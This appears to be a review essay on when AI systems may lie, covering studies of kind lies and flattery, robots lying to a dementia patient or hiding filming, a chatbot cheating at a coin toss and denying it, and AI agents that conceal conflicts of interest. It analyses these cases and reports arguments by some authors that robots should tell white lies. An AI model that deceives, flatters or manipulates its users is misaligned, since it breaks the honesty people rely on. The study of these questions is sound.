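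A strict standard would rule out some beneficial falsehoods. *Truthful AI* gives the example of a user who asks an AI system if a haircut looks good. Adding a caveat to false praise would spoil its effect. The system could decline to comment, but if it did so only for bad haircuts, users would soon learn what its silence meant. It would have to stay silent about all haircuts, and users would lose the honest praise too.

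Evans and colleagues would also consider tightly controlled exceptions, perhaps requiring systems to be truthful about when they might say something false. An exception for kind lies would be especially hard to enforce. *Truthful AI* points out that it is usually easier to check whether a statement is true than whether it did harm. To decide whether false praise was kind, an inspector would have to know what the user wanted and what the user could have done with the truth. A company whose chatbot flattered customers to keep them subscribed could also claim the exception.

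Alistair Isaac, a philosopher, and Will Bridewell, a computer scientist, reach a different conclusion in their 2017 chapter *White Lies and Silver Tongues*. They told Gizmodo that robots working as nurses, guides or teammates will need to deceive people, because deception is part of ordinary considerate behavior. Colleagues feign interest in each other's sports teams and compliment haircuts they don't like. These remarks hold a group together because they show interest in the other person. Bridewell adds that any robot that displays humanlike emotions would be deceptive, since nobody knows whether robots can have them.

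In their account, a robot needs three abilities to deceive well. It has to represent what other people believe and want, hold standing norms such as "be truthful" and "be polite", and represent ulterior motives, which are goals that can override those norms. It needs some of the same abilities to recognize other people's lies. When a salesperson says that a car's high mileage means it will last, a robot can recognize the lie only if it can represent the salesperson's real belief that high mileage is a bad sign.

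Their strongest example is a murderer who asks a robot where his intended victim is. A robot that can't lie can only stay silent, whereas a lie might send him the wrong way. An absolute ban on deception could therefore lead to the victim's death. But this lie doesn't help the person it deceives, so the example supports an exception for emergencies more than it supports white lies such as false praise for a haircut.

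The missing-care prediction is a more direct problem for their defense of white lies. A colleague's compliment builds goodwill because it shows that he wants to please. If people don't think a robot wants anything, its compliment may build no goodwill and still be false. Isaac, by contrast, expects that if robots tell socially useful lies, people will come to see them as more like themselves and will work with them more easily. Researchers could test which is right by measuring whether people feel closer to a robot after learning that its compliment was false.

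Kim, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?*, propose the same rule for humans and machines. A lie is wrong if it breaches trust that the speaker invited. When a car dealer claims that a car can't be sold for less than $25,000, the buyer knows that he is bargaining, and she may be lying about her own budget. If he says that mechanics recently certified the airbags, he invites her to believe him, so lying would be wrong. *Robot lies in health care* also bases its conditions for permissible deception on trust, as well as on the user's autonomy.

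Whether a speaker has invited trust depends partly on convention. Kim and colleagues suggest that a claim about price invites more trust in Scandinavia than in the United States, so the same lie could be wrong in one place and permissible in the other. Conventions may also differ between humans and machines. Buyers might believe everything a sales chatbot tells them, including what it says is its lowest price, and a chatbot has no face or voice that could reveal a bluff.

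Under this rule, it could be permissible for a dinner guest to falsely call a dish "delicious" but wrong for a chatbot to do so. A host knows that guests tend to praise the food, so he has little reason to rely on what they say. But when he asks a chatbot to judge a recipe, he wants information, and a chatbot that answers invites him to rely on it. The rule also leaves little room for comforting lies from anyone, because they work only if the listener believes them. By contrast, the lie about the price in *When is it permissible for artificial intelligence to lie?* is harmless because the buyer doesn't take it at face value.

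### Why popular approval doesn't settle the argument

Evans and colleagues fear that a system could give false praise to millions of people, until nobody can learn anything from its praise. Even if 80% of people in a survey approved of chatbots that praise bad haircuts, this concern would remain, because respondents would probably be thinking of one lie told to one person. They might also want chatbots to be honest as a general rule, just as people who approve of particular human lies still favor honesty as a policy.

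The survey would not prove Isaac and Bridewell right either. Their argument depends on compliments making people feel closer to the robot, and people can approve of the compliments without feeling closer. If 80% had disapproved instead, that might only mean people aren't used to robots that pay compliments.

Kim and colleagues give public opinion more of a role because, on their view, what people expect of a speaker helps determine whether a lie is wrong. But they would ask whether users expect a chatbot to tell them the truth, not whether they approve of its lies. A woman might approve of chatbots comforting other people with lies and still believe everything a chatbot tells her. Her approval would not make it permissible to lie to her, because she would still have accepted an invitation to trust.

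Approval can also rest on a factual mistake, because people tend to overestimate how much the truth will hurt, as Levine and Cohen found.

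## Experiments that compare human and machine liars

Researchers have run at least three experiments in which some participants judged a deception by a human and others judged the same deception by a machine. None found a significant difference in how acceptable participants considered the deception, how much they trusted the deceiver or how much they blamed it. These results fit the equal-treatment prediction. But none of the deceptions was meant to benefit the person deceived, and some of the comparisons were too imprecise to detect even a fairly large difference between judgments of humans and machines.

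### A lie on the footbridge

In *Is it morally acceptable for a system to lie to persuade me?*, Guerini, Pianesi and Stock (2014) adapted the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments in which killing one person saves several others. Participants usually judge the person who does the killing, but in this study they judged a speaker who tries to persuade someone else to do it.

In one situation, Alex stands on a footbridge next to a very large man while a runaway trolley heads for five people on the track below. If Alex pushes the man off, his body will stop the trolley. A voice on the intercom, which belongs to either the stationmaster or an intelligent surveillance computer, urges Alex to push. It gives one of four messages:

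- an honest argument, that the man will die but the five will live
- the same argument with a promise that Alex will become a hero
- the same argument with a warning that Alex will otherwise feel guilty for life
- a lie, that the man's weight will trigger an electronic system that stops the trolley, and that he can't die from this height.

In the other two situations, Alex could divert the trolley onto a track where it would kill one person, or could push the man to stop a train whose crash would start an epidemic that would kill half the world's population.

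The participants were 124 psychology students at a university in northern Italy. Each student judged only one persuader and said, for all 12 combinations of message and situation, whether it was morally acceptable for the persuader to use those words. The students accepted the honest argument 57% of the time, the lie 55%, the promise of heroism 37% and the warning about guilt 24%. Approval of the lie was 40% in the footbridge situation and about 60% in the other two. Who the persuader was made no significant difference, overall or for any particular message or situation.

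The lie did as well as the honest argument, which is odd because participants in the Number Game rated liars lower even when the lie was generous. With five lives at stake, the lie may have mattered little. Although the averages were similar, the students disagreed with one another. Guerini and colleagues analyzed which answers tended to go together and found that, apart from how much they tolerated persuasion in general, the students differed mainly in whether they leaned towards accepting the lies or the honest arguments. This pattern was the same for both persuaders.

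The researchers offer two explanations for the missing agent effect. Students may have judged the words rather than the speaker, because the persuader doesn't decide whether the man dies. Or they may have held the computer to the same obligations as a person, as Nass's work would suggest. The question's phrasing encouraged them to judge the words, so the answers measure approval of the act but are weak evidence of whether the speaker seemed kind or honest. The researchers also told students to suspend disbelief, as if watching a fantasy film, which may have discouraged them from wondering what a surveillance computer can know or want.

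The lie helps the people on the track rather than Alex, who would learn a moment later that the man was dead. Similarly, a lie to a murderer helps his intended victim.

### What people mean by a lie

People might judge a machine's false statement differently from a human's because they don't think it is a lie. Kneer (2021) tested this in *Can a Robot Lie?* by examining the folk concept of lying, which ordinary people use to decide whether to call something a lie.

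Research on what people count as a lie often starts from three criteria that Coleman and Kay tested in 1981: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive the listener. Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories that covered every combination of criteria met and unmet. Whether participants called a statement a lie depended most on the speaker's belief and least on whether the statement was actually false. When a speaker meant to deceive but her claim happened to be true, 70% said she was lying. Most of them would presumably say the same of Sartre's prisoner, who accidentally gave away his comrade's hiding place while trying to mislead his captors. Later studies have mostly agreed, although one found that people require a lie to be false.

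Whether a lie requires an intention to deceive is also controversial. Kneer gives the example of Sally, who is married and having an affair with Sue, a secretary at her office. All their colleagues know, and Sally knows that they know. When the two leave the Christmas party together, Sally announces that she is going home and will drop Sue off on the way. She can hardly expect anyone to believe her. Most people call such statements lies, but they also say the speaker intends to deceive, so the ordinary concept of lying may include that intention.

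When people decide whether a speaker has lied, what matters most to them is whether the speaker believed the statement was false and intended to deceive. A robot can easily say something false, but people may not attribute that belief or intention to it.

### The robot receptionist

In Kneer's story, Ken works at the reception desk of a London hotel. Half the participants read that he is an employee with several years' experience, and the other half that he is an advanced robot that can make its own decisions. Mary, the manager, does her paperwork on Monday afternoons and doesn't want anyone to disturb her. When a guest asks to speak to her, Ken thinks she is in her office but says she isn't in the hotel. In some versions she is in her office. In the others she has just left to run errands, so Ken has told the truth by accident.

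In a preregistered study, Kneer recruited 399 people in the United States and kept 333 after checking their attention and comprehension. The table shows how many answered yes to two of his questions. The figures for intention are estimated from his regression results.

| Question | Human, statement false | Robot, statement false | Human, true by accident | Robot, true by accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
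| Did Ken lie? | 92% | 92% | 75% | 64% |
| Did Ken intend to deceive the guest? | about 83% | about 85% | about 97% | about 78% |

When the statement was false, participants gave almost the same answers about the human and the robot. When it was true by accident, more participants said that the human had lied than said so of the robot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Participants also rated how much blame Ken deserved on a seven-point scale. They blamed him less when his statement turned out to be true, and their ratings did not differ significantly between the human and the robot.

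Kneer concludes that people apply the concept of lying to robots just as they do to humans. His results support this well for plainly false statements. When the statement was true by accident, however, participants were significantly less willing to say that the robot had intended to deceive than that the human had, with a gap of about 19 percentage points. Kneer thinks this gap probably explains why somewhat fewer people said the robot had lied, but he overlooks it when he concludes that people ascribe such intentions equally to robots and humans. Chance may have contributed to the gap, because much of it comes from the unusually high figure for the human, and there is no obvious reason why a human's intention should be clearer when his statement happens to be true.

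Part of the question is also settled for participants in the story, which describes what Ken "knows" and "thinks" even when he is a robot. A participant who doubts that robots have beliefs has to set that doubt aside to follow the plot. Kneer cites other work suggesting that this doubt may be uncommon. When Stuart and Kneer let participants say that an AI "knew" something only figuratively, most said instead that it literally knew.

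However, people don't attribute every kind of mental state to machines. In another experiment that Kneer describes, participants were willing to call a machine's painting art, but not to say that the machine had wanted to make it. So people might not believe that a robot wants to comfort a guest, even if they readily believe that it wants to deceive one.

We can't tell from Ken's lie whether they would. It is trivial enough to count as a white lie, but it benefits the manager, not the guest. Kneer chose this kind of lie because he considers harmful deception by machines more important than beneficial deception. His blame ratings suggest that people blame robots and humans about equally for an ordinary lie. But the missing-care prediction also depends on how much credit each gets for a kind motive, which Ken didn't have.

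### Deception as part of a job

In *Should My Agent Lie for Me?*, Sarkadi, Mei and Awad (2023) asked 424 participants in the United States about deception at work. Each participant read five stories about a secretary, a marketing expert, a lawyer, a spokesperson for a drug company and a government spokesperson. These characters were all humans for some participants and all AI-powered machines for others.

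The marketing machine, for instance, never gives false information. But it detects that most people wrongly think a quarter is more than a third, and it uses their mistake to make a deal look better than a competitor's. Under the traditional definition, this is misleading but not lying.

The researchers also varied the participant's place in the story. The agent deceived other people to benefit the participant, deceived the participant to benefit someone else, or deceived one stranger to benefit another. Participants answered questions on scales from 0 to 10. The table shows how answers about machines differed from answers about humans, after adjusting for participants' age, income, religiosity and other characteristics. The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, most calculated from the standard errors in the paper.

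| Question | Machine compared with human | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| How permissible is the agent's behavior? | +0.02 | −0.33 to +0.37 |
| How permissible is it to use the agent's services? | +0.04 | −0.37 to +0.45 |
| How likely are you to trust the agent? | −0.01 | −0.42 to +0.40 |
| How willing would you be to acquire its services? | +0.03 | −0.38 to +0.44 |
| How responsible is the agent? | −0.30 | −0.65 to +0.05 |
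| How responsible is whoever benefits? | −0.53 | −0.91 to −0.16 |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. When a machine did the deceiving, participants assigned less responsibility to the person or organization that benefited. Sarkadi and colleagues also write in their discussion that participants held the AI less responsible than the human, but their analysis found no significant difference between the two.

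The beneficiary's smaller share of responsibility may result from how the researchers asked the question. Participants who read about machines also rated the responsibility of the machine's developers, while those who read about humans had no such third party to rate. Each party had its own scale, so participants could raise one rating without lowering another, but they may still have divided responsibility among the parties. Alternatively, employing a machine may shield the employer from responsibility. Kneer worries about this too, and cites experiments in which people who acted through robots got less blame than they deserved. If so, a company that used a flattering chatbot to sell subscriptions would benefit from leaving the flattery to the machine.

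The participant's own position made little difference. Participants rated deceiving others on their behalf only about a third of a point more permissible than deceiving them on someone else's, and neither rating differed significantly from that for deception among strangers. Sarkadi and colleagues suggest that participants were lenient because each agent was doing what its job required. For example, a marketing expert who misleads customers by making a deal look good may still seem to be doing the job properly.

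None of the three arrangements is a prosocial lie, because the person who benefits is never the person the agent deceives. The trust question doesn't help much either, because it was about trust "in general", and an answer could reflect confidence in the agent's kindness, honesty or competence. A client might well trust a lawyer who deceives other people for her and still not believe what he tells her.

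### How large a difference the experiments could have missed

A difference that isn't statistically significant needn't be zero. What matters is how large a real difference the study could have overlooked.

In the trolley experiment, about 62 students judged each persuader. With groups of that size, the difference between the groups on a yes-or-no question has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. When Alex could divert the trolley, 57% of one group and 67% of the other accepted the lie, so the true gap could be anywhere from 27 points in that direction to 7 points in the opposite one. The published table labels the groups only 1 and 2, so readers can't tell which one judged the computer.

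On average across the three lies, 52% of one group and 57% of the other accepted them. Combining the lies reduces the margin of error somewhat, to between 10 and 17 points, depending on how consistently each student answered.

These margins are large compared with the effects that matter for prosocial lies. In Levine and Schweitzer's games, a record of kind lies shifted the two kinds of trust by 17 and 20 points. A difference of that size between judgments of humans and machines could go undetected on one question in the trolley experiment.

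The receptionist study is more precise, with a margin of error of about 8 points on the two figures of 92%. But when nearly everybody calls a blatant falsehood a lie, there is little room for a difference to appear, and a more ambiguous statement would be a harder test. The blame ratings are more informative because participants could answer anywhere on the scale. The results are compatible with a gap between human and robot of up to about 0.3 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual ratings spread). Blame fell by about 0.45 standard deviations when the statement happened to be true, so any difference in blame between the lying robot and the lying human in this story was probably smaller than that.

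Sarkadi and colleagues make the boldest claim, that any factor without a significant effect in their study has either a very small effect or none. They base this on a reported power of 99%, meaning a 99% chance of detecting a small effect. That figure seems to apply to their regression as a whole, which had 13 predictors, rather than to the comparison between humans and machines. Still, their results partly support the claim, because the real difference in permissibility between humans and machines is unlikely to be more than about 0.4 points on a scale from 0 to 10, a small difference.

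The calculation assumes that participants answered carefully, which is less certain. Of the 810 people recruited, only 424 passed the attention checks and finished. Among those 424, the more religious participants found the deception more permissible, trusted the deceiver more, and held everyone involved more responsible for it. They may sincerely hold all of these views, but people who tend to pick high numbers whatever the question would produce the same pattern. Careless answers also make the averages for humans and machines look more alike than they should.

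The study also combined all five jobs in each analysis. If participants were stricter with a machine lawyer and more lenient with a machine secretary, these differences could have canceled out. Sarkadi and colleagues call for an analysis that separates the stories.

Each person in the three experiments judged either humans or machines, so participants could have used different standards for each. Someone who rates a robot's blame at 4 out of 7 may mean that 4 is a lot for a robot. More participants wouldn't solve this problem. Asking each person about both agents would help, although it would also reveal what the researchers are interested in.

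Neither Kneer nor Sarkadi and colleagues included an honest speaker for comparison. So although participants trusted deceptive machines and humans equally in the job stories, this doesn't show that deception reduced trust in both equally. The trolley experiment did include honest arguments from both persuaders, but participants rated only how acceptable the persuaders' words were.

The experiments' age is another limitation. The machines in them are a surveillance computer, a robot receptionist and a set of imagined AI workers. The participants probably answered before most people had tried a chatbot such as ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, so they had to imagine a talking machine that deceives people. Many people now have a chatbot that regularly praises their work, and they may have decided how much its praise is worth. That experience could make them judge a machine's lies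 more strictly or more leniently, and experiments from 2014 and 2021 can't show which.

### A comforting lie from a robot

One small comparison does involve a lie told to comfort someone. In a story from *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, a robot tells a woman called Maria that her husband is alive when he is dead. The liar was always a robot in the main experiment, but some participants in an early pilot read about a human liar instead.

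In the pilot, 112 people who read about Maria judged whether the speaker's behavior was deceptive, answering yes, no or not sure. The answers for the human and the robot differed significantly, although the effect was fairly small. The researchers suggest that people may be more willing to see a robot as deceptive simply because it isn't human. If so, this is a kind of agent effect that Kneer didn't find when he asked whether Ken had lied.

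The agent didn't matter in every story. It made no significant difference when the human or robot secretly recorded someone.

Participants who read about Maria also had to say how they would justify the lie, and they most often mentioned sparing her feelings or preventing harm. People can evidently think of a kind reason for such a lie, but because participants were asked for a justification, their answers don't show that they thought the robot cared about Maria. They might have been describing what its designers wanted. The researchers ran the pilot mainly to test the stories, which they then revised, and they did not ask participants to compare the kindness or honesty of the two speakers. The pilot results are a reason to run a proper experiment, but they are weak evidence about how it would turn out.

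### The missing experiment

No experiment published by October 2026 seems to have compared a kind lie told by a human with the same lie told by an AI and measured both warmth and integrity. Some studies of chatbots measure the two traits separately, including the one on moral dilemmas that Dolan describes. The University of Basel's *Conversing with chatbots* reports that people saw a personalized chatbot as more benevolent but not as having significantly more integrity, and that integrity mattered more than benevolence for trust. Neither study, as described, compared a lying chatbot with a lying human.

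An experiment could fill the gap with a story about Maya, who asks an adviser about her muddled conference talk after giving it for the last time. The adviser is either a human or a chatbot, and says either that the talk was great or that it was muddled. Each participant would read one of these four versions and rate the adviser's kindness and truthfulness separately.

Unlike Kneer's, the story shouldn't describe what the adviser thinks. It could show the adviser telling a colleague that Maya's slides were muddled, and let participants draw their own conclusions about the praise. The rating scales should also include a "doesn't apply" option for questions about kindness, because a low score for a chatbot could otherwise mean either that it was unkind or that kindness doesn't apply to it.

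The key result is how much more the lie raises ratings of the human than ratings of the chatbot. Suppose the human adviser scores 5.5 for kindness after the lie and 4.5 after the truth, while the chatbot scores 4.2 and 4.0. The lie raises the human's score by 1.0 and the chatbot's by 0.2, so the agent effect on the lie is 0.8. The missing-care prediction is that this gap appears for kindness but not for truthfulness.

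To separate the effect of lying from the effect of generosity, a second set of stories could give the adviser a selfish motive, such as keeping Maya as a paying customer. People may suspect a commercial chatbot of this motive even when the story doesn't mention it.

Some participants could then play the trust game with the adviser and others the Rely-or-Verify game, to test whether participants act on their ratings. Both advisers could work for the same company, which would receive whatever the advisers don't return in the trust game. The researchers should also include advisers participants know nothing about, as a baseline.

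The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that kind lies raise the share of people who pass money to a human by 17 points, as they did in Levine and Schweitzer's study, but don't change the share who pass money to a chatbot. The trust game alone would need about 270 people in each of the four groups, or nearly 1,100 in total, to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference between human and chatbot. The trolley, receptionist and job experiments had fewer participants combined. If kind lies helped the chatbot half as much as the human, the game would need over 4,300 people. Ratings would probably require fewer, since a seven-point scale records more information than a yes-or-no choice.

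Researchers who expect no agent effect should decide in advance how small a difference they would treat as none. If they set the limit at 10 percentage points in either direction, they would need roughly 3,400 people to have a good chance of showing that any real difference falls within it.

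## Reactions to robots and chatbots that deceive

Studies with no human liar can show which deceptions people accept from a machine and what they do after it has misled them, but can't measure whether people judge humans and machines differently. In some of these studies, people judge a story about a robot or recall false answers from a chatbot. In others, they talk with an AI that has instructions or a reason to mislead them.

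### Three deceptive robots

In 2024, Rosero and colleagues ran the main experiment in *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, giving each of 498 participants one of three stories, including a revised version of the one about Maria. In the first, Maria, who has late-stage Alzheimer's, asks her care robot when her husband will be home. He died about three years earlier, but the robot tells her he will be home soon. In the second, a cleaning robot secretly records video as it works in a house that Alex is renting for a vacation. In the third, a robot in a home goods store helps a worker called Anita carry a couch and says it will be sore the next day, although it can't feel anything. Anita tells it to stop and asks another worker to take over.

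Each story represents a type of deception defined by the philosopher John Danaher. *Criticizing Danaher's Approach to Superficial State Deception* quotes his definitions. In external state deception, a robot gives a deceptive signal about something outside itself, such as the whereabouts of Maria's husband. In hidden state deception, it conceals a capacity or internal state that it has, such as its ability to film. In superficial state deception, it suggests a capacity or internal state that it lacks, such as pain. These categories are broader than lying because Danaher counts any signal that creates a false impression as deceptive.

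Participants rated how much they approved of the robot's behavior, from −100 to +100, and how deceptive it was, from 0 to 100. They also answered open-ended questions. The percentages in the table come from the published counts.

| | Lie to Maria | Hidden filming | Feigned pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average approval | +22.7 | −74.6 | −39.3 |
| Average deceptiveness | 62.4 | 78.3 | 60.4 |
| Called the behavior deceptive | 55% | 73% | 55% |
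| Gave one of the common justifications | 58% | 24% | 27% |
| Said nothing could justify it | 6% | 36% | 23% |

Participants considered the lie to Maria about as deceptive as the feigned pain, but on average they approved of the lie and disapproved of feigning pain, so something other than the amount of deception must explain the difference. Opinions about Maria's robot varied so widely, with a standard deviation of 59 points, that some participants must have viewed it unfavorably.

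Only 55% called the lie to Maria deceptive, which is odd because the robot had information that her husband was dead. In Kneer's study, 92% said the robot receptionist had lied when it made a false statement. "Deceptive" may sound more accusatory than "lied", and people who approve of a statement may not want to accuse the speaker. A kind motive also made human liars in the Number Game seem less dishonest.

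Of the 169 participants who read about Maria, 64 justified the lie as preventing harm and 34 as sparing her feelings. Among those who read about the filming, 23 suggested that the robot was guarding against robberies and 15 that it was checking the quality of its own cleaning. Forty-four people suggested that the robot feigned pain to bond with its co-workers, which accounted for nearly all the common justifications for that deception. This is close to the socially useful deception that Isaac and Bridewell defend, but average approval of the feigned pain was well below neutral.

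The ranking of the three robots fits the idea that people accept deception when it is kind. Only Maria's robot deceives someone for her own good. Her case also fits two of Levine's eight kinds of acceptable lie, since the truth would confuse her and she can do nothing about her husband's death. But the stories differ in many other ways. One takes place in a patient's home, one in a vacation rental and one in a store, and the filming also invades Alex's privacy. Rosero and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one story for each type of deception, so the experiment can't show that kindness caused the approval.

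Researchers could separate the effect of kindness from the effect of the type of deception by changing who benefits. The store robot might pretend to be in pain so that Anita, who is hiding a back injury, will put the couch down. The care robot might tell Maria that her husband is on his way to stop her questions from interrupting its cleaning. If kindness matters most, approval should rise in the first case and fall in the second, even though each robot's type of deception stays the same.

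A version of Maria's story in which the robot responds honestly would also help. The robot can't ignore her, because she would probably ask again, and it can't consult her doctor about every question. But it could ask her to talk about her husband, or suggest a cup of tea. Participants who approved of the lie might have preferred either of these responses.

*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* cites user studies suggesting that people are also open to a machine's lie when it is sure to improve the team's performance. The store robot's lie did the opposite, because pretending to be in pain left its work to a colleague. Participants may have objected to that result more than to the lie itself.

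### Pretending to care

Machines often feign concern, though they rarely feign pain. *Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) proposes four levels for how far a machine misleads people about being humanlike. At level 0, it makes no attempt to seem human. At level 1, it has some humanlike features but reminds users that it is a machine. At level 2, it says "I" and appears to have its own aims, and it does not correct users who believe that it has them. At level 3, it claims emotions, desires or a lasting self.

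The store robot's talk of soreness seems to belong at level 3, which Babel and colleagues would permit only when absolutely necessary. One of their examples is a machine that tells a suicidal person, "I will miss you if you die." They are more open to level 2 for exercise coaches that say "I believe in you!", though they consider even this disputable.

Both remarks are meant to help the listener, but their claim that the machine cares may be false. The lie to Maria is different because its benefit doesn't depend on what she thinks of the robot. A suicidal person who doesn't believe that a machine can miss anyone may get nothing from hearing one say it would miss them. Babel and colleagues offer a framework for designers, not data on users, so experiments are still needed to test whether such remarks comfort people who know they are talking to a machine.

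### Who else did the deceiving

Rosero and colleagues also asked participants whether anyone besides the robot had been deceptive. In the filming story, 111 of 161 participants named the owner or manager of the house, and 16 named the robot's programmer or creator. About three-quarters of those who read the other two stories named nobody.

The difference may arise because a homeowner has obvious uses for video of guests, while nobody clearly profits from the kind lie in Maria's story. Still, 36 of the people who read about Maria (21%) named a programmer or developer, compared with 10% for the filming and 13% for the feigned pain.

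Others knew that someone had programmed the robot but didn't call that person deceptive. Among participants who described the store robot as programmed, 62% named no other deceiver. Rosero and colleagues relate this to work by Gratch and Fast on indirect action, in which people do harm through someone or something else, which eases the pressure on them to behave well. In one of Gratch and Fast's studies, students preparing for an exam received harsh feedback from an on-screen character. They blamed the character less when they thought it was an AI that someone had programmed beforehand than when they thought a person was controlling it live.

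A participant could call the programmer deceptive without blaming them, because the participant might think that lying to Maria was right. The researchers also didn't ask who deserved credit for sparing her. If people credit the designers, they could consider a robot's lie kind without seeing the robot itself as any warmer.

### False answers from chatbots

Chatbots do tell their users falsehoods, though few of these are kind lies. In *Banal Deception and Human-AI Ecosystems*, Zhan, Xu and colleagues surveyed 220 people about misleading answers from ChatGPT and interviewed 12 of them. They take the term "banal deception" from Natale, and it covers false or misleading output that people accept because of their own mental shortcuts and the setting in which they read it, even if the machine has no intention to deceive.

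About 54% of participants had come across oversimplified answers and 42% outdated ones, most often when using ChatGPT for research. They held developers and the platforms that host the chatbot responsible, and to a lesser extent users. In the interviews, people described becoming more cautious after they noticed a false answer. The loss of trust wasn't always permanent, and some people who had started out distrustful came to trust ChatGPT more as they found it useful.

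These answers provide little evidence about flattery. Participants chose from five categories the researchers had prepared: oversimplification, outdated information, factual inaccuracies, misleading implications and fabricated stories. False praise wasn't on the list, and a user might not think of it as deception. People also can't report a falsehood they never noticed, so the caution they described applies only to deceptions they detected.

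Banks (2025), in *Perceptions of AI Bad Behavior*, interviewed 28 people who were not AI experts and showed them invented conversations with ChatGPT. In one, the chatbot helps someone plan a trip to Hawaii and recommends a hotel inside a volcano, a beach with rainbow-colored sand and a rare flying dog that brings gifts. Fifteen participants called this bad behavior, nine had mixed or unclear views, and four called it good. Those four thought the chatbot was being creative and helpful, and did not notice that its suggestions were false.

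Participants who objected mostly described the answers as hallucination, the usual word for a chatbot's unintended inventions. Banks counted 19 such remarks and only 7 that suggested lying or misleading. Participants saw trickery much more readily when the chatbot had something to gain. In another conversation, the chatbot proposes a coin toss in which the user must donate to an AI welfare charity if she loses. The chatbot wins three times in a row and denies cheating. Twenty participants called that bad, often with words such as "manipulation" and "scamming". People therefore seem more likely to treat a machine's falsehood as a lie when they can see a motive for it.

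In the conversation closest to a selfish truth, or at least a hurtful one, a user who has had a rough day asks for a confidence boost. The chatbot offers some tough love, then suggests that the user may be a flop and that people may find them exhausting. Sixteen participants called this bad, objecting that it hurt someone who was already down and didn't give the encouragement the user had asked for. Some also disliked the chatbot's attempts at sympathy. One compared them to greeting cards, and others complained that the chatbot gave advice about bad days without ever having had one.

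These participants wanted the chatbot to be kind but didn't believe its kindness could be sincere, which is roughly the assumption behind the missing-care prediction. Banks's evidence is thin, though. She recruited a small, mostly liberal group, analyzed the interviews alone, and didn't show anyone a version in which the chatbot gave false encouragement.

As in Zhan's survey, participants often looked for a human to blame. One said that "the worst parts of ChatGPT are the humans behind it". Others blamed the user in the story for writing a vague request or for continuing to argue with a machine instead of walking away. People might also blame a user who asks for a confidence boost and gets flattery.

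### An AI with something to hide

Readers of a story can usually see that a machine is deceiving someone, but users in a live conversation often can't. *Imperfectly Cooperative Human-AI Interactions* (Cohen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when users see some of the machine's reasoning. In the experiment, 290 people in the United States conversed with an AI whose goals partly conflicted with theirs. Two of the five situations were job negotiations. The other three came from AI-LieDar, a set of scenarios in which an AI has motives both to lie and to tell the truth. In these, a sales agent can hide that a product is unsuitable, an assistant conceals conflicting professional interests to make a connection, and a health organization's representative has reason to play down travel restrictions to prevent public panic. The health scenario resembles a paternalistic lie, and also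 the early pandemic advice against masks.

The researchers set five features of the AI to high or low in each conversation, including how warm it sounded and whether it occasionally showed the user its reasoning. Participants then rated how truthful it had been, and a separate language model rated the same conversations.

In the sales and health conversations, showing the AI's reasoning raised the language model's ratings of the AI's truthfulness but lowered those of the participants. Participants in the job negotiations also found the AI less truthful when they could see its reasoning. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the reasoning revealed the conflict between the AI's goals and the user's, which made people suspicious of whatever the AI said. But people didn't simply dislike the more open AI, because seeing its reasoning in the health conversation also made them more likely to feel that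 they had achieved their own goals.

In the conversation about professional connections, participants also rated an AI with a warm manner as less truthful than a colder one. A friendly tone may look like salesmanship when the speaker seems to want something.

All these effects are uncertain. Each situation had 58 participants, so if the researchers divided them evenly among the five versions of the AI, only about a dozen people saw each one. The analysis estimates the direction and strength of the effects but includes no significance tests. The AI could also tell the truth, so a participant who rated it untruthful may have been wrong.

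In the coin-flip games of Lupoli and colleagues, human liars who explained their good intentions improved their ratings only slightly. If this pattern holds for chatbots, one that admits it said something false to spare a user's feelings may not be forgiven. Explaining could work even less well for a chatbot, because users would learn that it decides when to tell them the truth.

### Following an adviser that is always wrong

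*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) measured what people do after a machine has misled them several times. Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot for up to five minutes each and answered again.

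The researchers assigned the chatbot an answer to argue for in each conversation and explicitly allowed it to say false things. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the participant's group. It agreed with the participant's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed. The researchers wanted to know how many participants would switch to its answer.

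The first two experiments used university students and OpenAI's GPT-4.5. Participants learned the correct answer after each conversation in the first experiment but not in the second. The third experiment randomly assigned participants to receive this feedback or not. It also made the last step, the fifth question, harder for the chatbot, which now had to persuade participants to abandon the correct answer they had been most confident in.

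| Experiment | Told the correct answers? | Switched after the chatbot had always been right | Switched after it had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

With feedback, people relied much less on a chatbot that had misled them. Without it, four wrong answers in a row made no detectable difference. (The gap between 38% and 48% in the last row is not statistically significant.)

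The 61% in the first experiment overstates how many people the discredited chatbot persuaded. Participants had felt very unsure about the last question, and some would have changed their answers anyway. Jones and colleagues estimate the share who would switch by chance as (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the participant's confidence from 0 to 1, so someone with no confidence would switch half the time and someone who was certain never would. The average was 40%, so the chatbot persuaded more people than chance would explain, but far fewer than 61%. In the third experiment, 21% followed a discredited chatbot, which was not clearly above the roughly 3% expected by chance.

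In the third experiment, some participants saw only the chatbot's answer, given as a one-line hint. Far fewer people followed these hints than followed the chatbot in conversation, but with feedback they too learned to ignore a source that was always wrong (6% followed it, against 25% for a source that was always right). A good record did not help the chatbot significantly more in conversation than in hints. People seem to learn how reliable a chatbot is by checking it against the facts, much as they would with a thermometer.

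Reliance on the chatbot was also high from the first conversation and mostly fell when participants saw evidence of mistakes. Jones and colleagues had expected people to be wary at first and to rely on the chatbot more as it proved reliable.

The participants' opinions of the chatbot didn't always match what they did. In the first experiment, people whose chatbot had always been wrong rated their likelihood of following its advice in a real situation at only 2.5 out of 7, though most of them had just followed it. In the second, where nobody learned the right answers, participants still thought the always-wrong chatbot made more errors than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally often. Ratings in a scenario study could therefore suggest that people will stop listening to a deceptive machine when in practice they keep taking its advice.

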